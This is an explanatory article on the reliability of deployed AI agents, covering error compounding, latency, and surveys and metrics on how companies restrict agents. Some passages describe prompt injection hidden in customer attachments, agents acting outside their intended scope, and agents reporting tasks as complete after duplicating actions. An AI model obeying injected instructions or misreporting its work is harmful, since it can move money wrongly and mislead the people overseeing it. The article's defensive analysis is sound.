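# The reliability of deployed AI agents: correctness, latency and security

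## What a deployed agent is and why its three requirements conflict

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling other software. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers add a program that runs some of that text as instructions to other software (query this database, send this email), returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is complete. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork and sort through technical faults.

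A deployed agent has to get the right result, get it soon enough, and do no damage along the way. Improving one of these often makes another worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of working systems, found that builders had the most difficulty making agents consistently correct.

### The loop, and who has the last word

A customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software passes the message to the model, with the shop's instructions and a list of tools the model may use. The model responds with a tool call, a request in a set format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The first call looks up the order number. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, runs the lookup and adds the order record to the text the model reads next. The record shows a $60 kettle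 delivered nine days ago. The model then looks up the refund policy, which covers damaged goods for 30 days, and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. After the payment service confirms the refund, the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. Since this reply contains no tool call, the scaffold ends the loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this exit rule and adds a maximum number of turns to stop runs that would otherwise go on indefinitely.

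A programmer could build the same service without letting the model choose its steps. Code would extract the order number, always fetch the order and the policy, ask the model whether the message describes damage that the policy covers, and pay the refund if the answer is yes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. The workflow is more predictable, and the code can take the refund amount straight from the order record, so the model never writes the figure. But the workflow copes badly with a customer who wants a refund on one order and a replacement for another. A programmer can add a branch for that case, but only for cases somebody has thought of. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, which may not include an agent.

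Whether the system's output is advice or a final action also matters. An agent without the refund tool can still read the complaint, find the order and recommend a refund to an employee, who then decides. If the agent has the tool, its decision takes effect at once, and recovering a mistaken payment depends on the customer's cooperation. Many deployments fall between these cases, with the agent proposing an action and a person approving it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls made through the company's programming interface and estimated that 73% came from agents with a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures rely on a language model's classifications of one company's traffic. Nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, where a bad edit is usually easy to undo, so the share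 of irreversible actions could be much higher in customer service.

An agent's advice can also have consequences. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested to Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that the airline's reduced bereavement fare could be claimed afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this, according to the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to the CTV News article *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The airline was liable because Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot wrote, even though the chatbot had moved no money.

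### Correctness, latency and security

For the refund agent, correctness means that the shop's records end up as the facts and the policy require, and that the agent broke no rule on the way there. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a booking but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The same guide outlines a test for a refund agent, which checks that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation.

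Latency is the time from a request to a usable response. It accumulates over the loop because the model needs the result of each step before it can choose the next. If each of five steps takes three seconds, the customer waits fifteen, which is a long silence on the telephone but would go unnoticed by email. Most builders can tolerate some delay. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66% were allowed to take minutes or longer, and only 5 of their 20 interview cases needed a response in real time.

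Security concerns the harm an agent can do with its access, whether an attacker steers it or it makes a mistake on its own. It depends less on how often the agent makes mistakes than on what its tools let it do. A refund tool that accepts any amount for any account is riskier than one that can refund only the price of the order being discussed, even if the same model uses both.

Software companies look for faults before release by running a program on a fixed input and comparing the result with an expected output. This relies on the program giving the same output each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why the method suits agents badly. A language model's output involves chance, so an unchanged agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. There may also be several correct outputs. One good reply to the kettle complaint issues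 the refund immediately, while another first asks for a photograph, and the wording varies too.

Checking the final state of the database avoids having to judge the agent's wording, but people can still disagree about what the right result is. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a flaw in the test, but an airline might well disagree.

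A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that fails one time in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. So 300 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and only if the trials resemble what customers will send. An average success rate also doesn't show whether the same failures recur or how much harm they do, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy.

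### How step errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that chance is 90% for ten steps, drops below one half at 69 steps, and is 37% for a hundred. The refund takes five steps (reading, looking up, checking, paying and reporting), so it would succeed 95% of the time. A shop with a thousand such requests a day would mishandle about fifty of them.

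Solving for *n* gives the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*: *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from this formula, since when *p* is close to 1, a small increase in it allows much longer tasks. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length at which half of attempts succeed from 69 steps to 693. Still, for a hundred-step task to succeed nine times in ten, the agent can make only about one error in 950 steps.

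The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can recover from many of them. If the model mistypes the order number, the lookup returns nothing, and the model can try again within a few seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recovery matters with an invented example. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten has not permanently failed after a hundred steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, that rises to about six in ten.

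Real agents often miss the opportunity to correct an error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. An experiment that Wang and colleagues cite helps explain the misses. When researchers planted faults in the tools, agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A lookup that returns nothing is easier to notice than one that returns a different order for a similar kettle. The wrong order comes with no error message, and the agent can carry out every later step perfectly on it.

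That example also breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by having models keep a running sum over many turns and altering the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made next. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected, so the effect may matter less for current agents than it did for older ones. One error can still lead to others when an agent relies on a false assumption that nobody corrects.

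When errors are correlated, more runs can be flawless than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent performs runs of 100 steps. Nine out of ten runs contain no errors, and in the tenth every step has a 10% chance of going wrong. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but 90% of the runs are flawless, where the formula predicts 37%. Some evidence suggests that agents behave a little like this. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. For a company, this is a different problem from errors spread evenly across runs, because the average may look excellent while somebody still has to notice and stop the few runs that do the damage.

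The shape of the decline over longer tasks is also less certain than the formula implies. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. He withdrew this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the chance of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but one gives a twentieth of the other's estimate for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. The estimates are therefore worst for companies that need 99% reliability.

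### The conflicts in one refund

The shop with fifty bad refunds a day could add a second check by having another model read the order, the policy and the proposed payment before any money moves. At three seconds a step, the customer would then wait eighteen seconds instead of fifteen. The gain in correctness depends on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. If both read the same wrong order record, both will probably approve the payment. To save time, OpenAI's guide describes running checks alongside the agent and interrupting it if one fails. This works for a written reply, because the scaffold can hold the reply until the check is finished. But interrupting the agent can't stop a payment that has already gone out, so a check on the payment has to come first, and the customer has to wait for it.

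Human approval takes longer, from a minute to a night, depending on who is at work. OpenAI suggests rating each tool by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible and how much money is involved, and it lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person. A shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 and send larger ones to staff. Most customers then get an answer in seconds, and the shop can lose at most $100 on any refund the agent pays without approval. But a fraudster who learns the limit can send many requests for $99, so the shop also needs a cap on the total paid each day. On a busy day, that cap will delay refunds to honest customers.

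Latency and correctness also conflict when a payment request gets no answer. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so trying again risks paying twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in this situation with simulated services. The strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when they could check the records to find out whether it had gone through. They duplicated it in 56% when the original request was still in transit and not yet in the records. Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

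This conflict has a good remedy outside the model. The service can accept a label, known as an idempotency key, with each request and ignore any repeat that carries the same key. When Li offered these keys for every action that changed something, duplicates fell from 28% of episodes to 4%, with no extra waiting. Li's simulated refund tool ignored repeats by design, so the duplicates arose in other actions, such as sending emails. A shop whose payment service lacks that protection would have the problem with refunds too.

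Taking away the refund tool prevents the agent from making a wrong payment. It also removes most of the benefit of having the agent, because an employee must make every payment while the customer waits. The agent becomes an adviser that is useful for gathering the facts of a case but can still promise a customer something the shop does not offer.

Attachments bring security into conflict with correctness. A photograph of the broken kettle or a forwarded message from the courier helps the agent tell a real claim from a false one. But whoever wrote the attachment can hide instructions in it, and the model, which can issue refunds, may obey them as if they came from the shop. This attack is known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that a more open environment gives attackers more ways in, and that more tools let them do more once they are inside. If the shop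 refuses attachments, it closes this route, but attackers can still put instructions in the customer's message. The shop also has to go back to taking the customer's word or asking an employee to look at the photograph.

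## How teams build agents that reach production

Every company that deploys an agent has to settle the conflicts in the refund example. Most of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* did so by restricting the agent. They kept its runs short, fixed the order of its steps, or withheld the tools that could do harm. Pan and colleagues released the study in December 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning selected it for an oral presentation in 2026. Pan and colleagues asked the people who build the systems how many steps an agent may take, which models it runs on and what it may change, whereas many surveys about agents cover executives' opinions of the technology.

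### Who took part

The researchers gathered their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users. Fourteen teams had systems in full production and six were in a final pilot. The agents' jobs included processing insurance claims, answering employees' HR questions, speeding up database queries and diagnosing faults in live services. Fifteen of the 20 organizations were mature or close to it. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The teams took part anonymously, so outsiders can't compare their accounts with how their agents behave.

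The survey was open from July 28 to October 29. It had 47 questions and went out through events at Berkeley, an industry meetup and social networks. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and the study's main percentages come from these. Most are based on fewer than 86 answers, because every question was optional and some appeared only after particular replies to earlier ones.

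| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 survey answers |
| Take fewer than five steps | 47% | 28 of 60 survey answers |
| Depend on people to evaluate the output | 74% | 23 of 31 survey answers |
| Retrieve confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 20 of 29 survey answers |
| Have core technical performance as their main difficulty | 38% | 11 of 29 survey answers |
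| Follow a structured workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 interviews |
| Use models without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 interviews |
| Run on a scaffold the team wrote itself | 85% | 17 of 20 interviews |

The sample isn't random, and even if it were, the 68%, which comes from 60 answers about steps, would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The margin for the 38% who named technical performance would be about 18 points. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting people with agents in service favours successful projects and experienced builders. They add that the models changed during the interview period, so the later teams may be describing different technology from the earlier ones. Recruiting at research events probably also favoured people who follow work on agents closely.

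### Short runs along fixed paths

Interviewed teams said they deliberately limit the number of steps because the problems are complex, a model's plans are unpredictable and long runs take time.

Limiting how many steps an agent takes before a person checks its work can keep errors from accumulating. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, most unsupervised runs of a hundred steps would contain an error. If a person inspects the work every ten steps and corrects any mistakes, each stretch starts free of earlier errors, and about nine stretches in ten need no correction. This requires ten inspections per hundred-step task, and helps little if the inspector overlooks the errors.

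Most of the interviewed teams also set the agent's steps in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each step, but the developers choose the steps and their order. Customer-facing systems tend to be stricter. Some teams require the agent to search a single store of documents instead of letting the model decide whether and where to search. This prevents the agent from skipping the search and answering from memory, but it will do badly on questions that store can't answer.

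Anthropic would call many of these systems workflows rather than agents. Pan and colleagues let survey respondents decide what counted as an agent, so their finding that production agents follow fixed paths depends partly on how loosely companies use the word. A study limited to systems that choose their own steps would probably have found longer runs and fewer deployments. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams lets its agent explore without a set path, and that team runs the agent in a sandbox and tests its output automatically.

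Teams mostly use off-the-shelf models. They usually choose the most capable one available, because even an expensive model costs little compared with the specialists' time it saves. They write the model's instructions largely by hand, and only one of the 20 teams had tried software that tunes the wording automatically.

A better model can break a working agent, so some teams keep an old model running. Developers adjust their instructions, and the code that handles the replies, to the habits of one model. Suppose the old model looked up an order whenever a customer mentioned one, and its replacement first asks the customer to confirm the number. A workflow that expects a lookup at that point will stall, even if asking first is more careful. Keeping the old model avoids the problem, but the team misses whatever the new one does better. Teams don't always have that choice. In a guide described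 by 李 (2026) in *做出来容易上线难*, Amazon's cloud business warns that a provider may upgrade a model in the background, so that an agent's quality changes although nobody has touched its code. Pan and colleagues think such changes also discourage teams from training models further, since the next version may waste the effort.

Most of the interviewed teams wrote their own scaffold because the basic loop is short, custom code connects more easily to a company's internal systems, and some companies' security rules forbid outside libraries. In the survey, however, a majority used a ready-made framework. The two groups evidently differ, so counts from the interviews don't show what is typical of the survey respondents.

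### What the restrictions prevent and what they cost

Pan and colleagues point out a paradox in their results. Builders most often name core technical performance as their main difficulty, ahead of compliance (five of 29) and governance (one), yet their systems are in use. This category includes speed and scale as well as reliability, but the interviews also show teams struggling to make agents consistently correct. Their explanation is that teams restrict both the agent's freedom and its environment. A team that does this no longer needs every action to be right, as long as it can catch a bad final result before it does harm.

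The first version of the paper lists four kinds of restriction that interviewed teams used for security. The most common, used by six teams, is read-only access. One such agent investigates faults in a company's live systems, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. If the agent's account has no write permission, neither a mistake nor a prompt injection can make it delete anything. An instruction not to write would be much weaker protection, because the model may not follow it. The drawback of read-only access is that repairs are slower, since someone has to read the report and act on it, even when a service fails at night.

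Read access also carries risks. Of the 29 systems for which survey respondents answered the question, 20 retrieve confidential or sensitive data, and an agent can disclose what it reads if it has any way of sending text to the wrong person. An agent with only read access can also give bad advice, as happened at Air Canada.

Three teams run their coding agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. An agent that migrates old code to a new version, for instance, edits and tests a mirrored copy, so a bad edit damages only that copy. Other software checks the changes before they reach the real code. The team has to build the copy and keep it accurate, and a change that works there may still fail on live data that the copy lacks. The method also requires a reliable check, such as compiling and testing the code. There is no comparable test for whether an insurance claim deserved approval.

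One team wrote a software layer around the company's production tools. The agent can call only the functions in that layer, which hides how the tools work. In the refund shop, such a layer could offer a single function that takes an order number, reads the price from the shop's records and refunds exactly that amount. The agent then can't make up an amount or send money to an outside account. It can still refund the wrong order, because the function accepts any valid order number. Engineers also have to write and maintain a function for each permitted action, and the agent can't help when a customer needs something they didn't foresee.

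Another team tried to give its agent the same access rights as the person using it, so that employees couldn't get information from the agent that they weren't allowed to see. The team struggled because permissions on tools and on individual documents can conflict, and the agent could get around the intended limits where they did. For example, a search tool might have broader access than the employee and return a passage from a file the employee can't open. Even rights that match the user's exactly may be broader than the task requires. A finance director's agent would have all of the director's access even when booking a meeting room, and an attacker could use all of it through a prompt injection. Under least privilege, the agent would have only the access it needs to book the room.

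These counts may understate how common the restrictions are, because they include only what teams described in an interview that had 11 topics to cover. A team that isn't among the six could still run a read-only agent. Some teams also combined restrictions, such as read-only access with a sandbox.

Just over half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees, which adds further protection because employees can recognize a bad answer and ask a colleague about it. Pan and colleagues consider security an open problem for agents that move beyond such settings, because many teams currently get it as a by-product of cautious design. For example, an agent that only drafts replies for staff hardly needs a separate defence against making payments, but it will need one if the company later lets it issue refunds.

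### Whether restriction caused the success

All 20 interviewed teams had an agent in use, so the interviews contain no failed projects for comparison. If 16 of every 20 abandoned agents had also followed structured workflows, workflows would be equally common among successes and failures, and the study's figures would be the same. In the summary for general readers that accompanies the conference version, Pan and colleagues write that "the best agents are deliberately simple", which goes further than this evidence allows, since they never ranked the agents. None of the 20 teams reported using a standard measure of reliability, such as the share of time a service is available, that could show whether the more restricted agents failed less.

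The survey allows a rough comparison between the 60 respondents with deployed agents and the 29 others who answered the question about steps. The others' agents, which included prototypes, research projects and retired systems, more often ran for tens of steps or without any limit. Pan and colleagues infer that teams tighten the limits as they approach deployment, but they didn't follow any system over time. Agents with loose limits may fail before they reach customers, which would strengthen the case for restriction. Or researchers may have built many of these prototypes with no intention of deploying them, in which case the difference has little bearing on what makes a deployment succeed.

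An agent whose account can't write to a database can't delete its contents, however badly it reasons. The restriction limits that kind of damage regardless of which projects the study sampled. But the study can't establish that limiting damage was the reason these projects survived when others didn't.

Good preparation is another possible reason. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviews agents at banks, utilities, retailers and other organizations outside the technology industry. Getting them into production often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent to support fans. A company with documented processes can more easily turn one of them into a fixed workflow,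 and its agent also has better records to read. Preparation could therefore explain both the use of workflows and the success. Lorica also gives an idea of how many projects a study of deployed agents leaves out. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its trial AI projects had never reached widespread deployment.

Pan and colleagues' interviews don't include failures and can't show how many of the 20 systems stayed in production. A survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch does include failures. According to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. The share was higher, at 81%, among those with the most mature governance, even though careful management might be expected to keep agents in service. One possible explanation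 is that governance consists of policies and committees that don't change what an agent can access. Well-governed companies may also notice more faults and act on them sooner.

Whether better models will make these restrictions unnecessary depends on why teams impose them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which evaluates leading models in realistic simulated environments, attributes the practices observed by Pan and colleagues to models not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long. On that view, companies should loosen the restrictions as models improve.

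An industrial case suggests that some limits on agents will remain even as models improve. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that helps to run a recommender system, the kind of software that decides which items to show each user. The agent diagnoses problems and drafts changes, and a human operator decides whether to apply them. The developers kept the operator for two reasons. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on their own terms but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also sometimes based decisions on things nobody had written down for the agent, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. A stronger model might think to ask whether a freeze is in force, but it would still need the operator to tell it about one that nobody had recorded. The evidence comes from only 16 runs over eight days with test users.

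### How much autonomy companies allowed in 2026

Business leaders outside the study were also cautious. In July 2025, the month the study's survey opened, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders around the world. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Fortune, 2025), and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the research and had no obvious interest in such a low figure.

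Models improved considerably over the following year, but most people who work with agents kept supervising them. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It reported that 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found in its own survey that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that 13% of organizations rely only on fully autonomous agents.

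In several monthly surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat has asked whether organizations let changes go into production based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that in August, 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were building toward it within a year, compared with 75% in July. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them worked at organizations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people.

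A drop of 19 points would rarely happen by chance in two random samples of that size. But VentureBeat's samples are separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and such groups can differ from month to month in ways unrelated to agents. Plumb checked one such difference. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the drop also appeared among them, from 88% to 61%. Other differences could remain. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organizations that fully trust automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, and so many organizations are unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly.

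VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), put the combined share at 66% of 157 enterprises, so July was a peak, and the fall is smaller when measured from June. The combined share also includes companies that only plan to allow unreviewed changes. The share that already allowed them for low-risk agents hardly moved, from 34% in June to 32% in August, while the share building toward it fell from 33% to 24%. If the surveys show any change over the summer, it is mostly in plans.

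Part of the disagreement between surveys comes from whom they ask. Welsh (2026), in *New report*, describes a survey of more than 2,500 people by the software-testing company Tricentis, in which 81% of chief executives trusted AI-driven software delivery but only 50% of the directors responsible for quality did. The form of the question matters just as much. According to RCPmag (2026), the consultancy Caylent found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents make production changes on their own under specific conditions, which could include approval gates, automated tests, policy limits and a way to undo the change. The 98% can therefore include leaders who would require all of these and let an agent do very little on its own.

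Stack Overflow's figures probably come closest to daily practice, because many of its respondents work with agents themselves and the questions concern what they do now. The VentureBeat surveys are more useful for learning who reviews a change before it goes live. Neither source measures how well the limits on agents work. In a survey by the research firm EMA, about two-thirds of enterprises had seen an agent go beyond its intended task (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In another survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how they approve and control it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Many companies evidently don't expect their limits to hold.

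The deployments that Lorica reviewed in November 2026 resemble those in Pan and colleagues' interviews, though on a larger scale. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate the simulations used in grid planning, but engineers check the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialized agents work in sequence to help draft a credit memo, and employees are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from the companies or their suppliers. Such accounts are better evidence of how a company organizes the work than of how much it gains.

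Staff at the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that a heavily scripted workflow can leave an agent unable to handle a situation its developers didn't anticipate. Lyft therefore doesn't prescribe every step its agent takes, though it sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people. Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority without necessarily limiting how it reasons. The practices that Pan and colleagues found include both kinds of limit. A structured workflow restricts how an agent reaches an answer, while read-only access restricts what it can do once it has one. The refund shop could drop the fixed workflow so that its agent can help the customer who wants one order refunded and another replaced. It could still keep a refund tool that pays only the price of the order.

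Companies still need to decide when to give an agent more authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, using data on their performance. Human approval can supply such data, since the shop can count how often its staff reject a proposed refund. But the count is useful only if staff check each request carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant worried about an agent's permission requests at first but later noticed that they were all much alike. If the shop's employees begin to approve refunds without reading them, the agent's record will improve without the agent becoming more reliable, and the shop may raise the limit as a result.

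## Measuring whether agents behave the same way twice

Before a shop raises the amount its agent may refund without approval, it can give the agent the same request several times and see whether the result changes. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. One fails on every gift-card request and no others. The other can fail on any request, and might get the same one right an hour later. The shop can send the first agent's gift-card requests to an employee, but it can't do the same with the second agent's failures because nobody knows in advance which requests will go wrong.

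### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. This suits programming, because a test suite can pick out an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, for work such as customer service, where the agent usually gets one attempt. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks.

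Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. If it always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^k is 90% for any *k*. For an average success rate *a*, pass^k always lies between *a*ᵏ, when every task has the same chance of success, and *a*, when each task either always or never succeeds.

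Testers estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the obvious estimate of pass^k is (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, but with few runs it comes out too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead use the fraction of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. This fraction is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 0.30, whereas squaring 0.6 gives 0.36. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) makes a similar correction to pass@k, for which the obvious estimate comes out too low.

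In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. The agent has tools to read and change a shop's or airline's database, and a document of rules to follow. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include two amounts the customer needs to know.

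GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently on others. Some of the inconsistency came from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues used the least random setting for the agent's model but let the customer word the same request differently each time.

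Pass@k also matters to a shop, because a dishonest customer can keep asking for a refund. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government's standards institute, argues that inconsistency is a security weakness even when nobody is attacking. Its example is an airline agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five. Even an agent that grants a forbidden refund only one time in ten gives a customer who asks eight times a 57% chance of getting the money. A payment tool that enforces the refund policy itself would prevent this, provided the policy is simple enough to write as code.

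### Four parts of reliability

To measure more than repeated success, Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable, identified four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence it.

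An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way under the same conditions. For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Three successes in five runs give *p* = 0.6 and a score of 0.04, four give a score of 0.36, and five give 1. Zero successes also give 1, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so readers need both to interpret it.

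This formula corrects an earlier one, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, so that four successes in five scored no better than three. Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Scores from the first version of the paper, which put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, are therefore out of date. The corrected formula still slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs of each task instead of 0, because some tasks would produce four or five matching results by chance. The Princeton researchers chose a formula that describes the runs they observed rather than estimating the agent's underlying tendency.

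The other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked across runs. One compares how often it used each type of action, and another compares the order of its actions. A third compares its use of resources such as time and money, since an agent that makes 3 tool calls for a request one day and 47 for the same request the next is hard to budget for.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers phrase requests differently scores 0.75. The study tests changes in wording, changes in data and tool formats, and tool failures.

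Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the agent's success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

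An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between its successes and failures. If it gets 70% of tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The study therefore scores predictability with a version of the Brier score, which reflects both qualities. It equals 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

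The study defines safety narrowly, by how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm could follow. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. If 4% of runs break a rule and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that causes a catastrophe in one run out of a hundred could still score 0.99. Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

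### How 15 models did

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each attempted two sets of tasks five times. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second set is 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. They used the least random setting on models that have one. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools.

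Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on GAIA's open web.

The overall score rose only slightly, partly because of how the study calculates it. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and all 15 agents on Princeton University's dashboard score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so newer models had little room to improve. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84. Accuracy and reliability are also related across agents. The four most accurate agents, which get 75% to 80% of tasks right, are also the four most reliable overall.

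Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which gets 17% of tasks right, scores 0.80, evidently because it fails most tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them.

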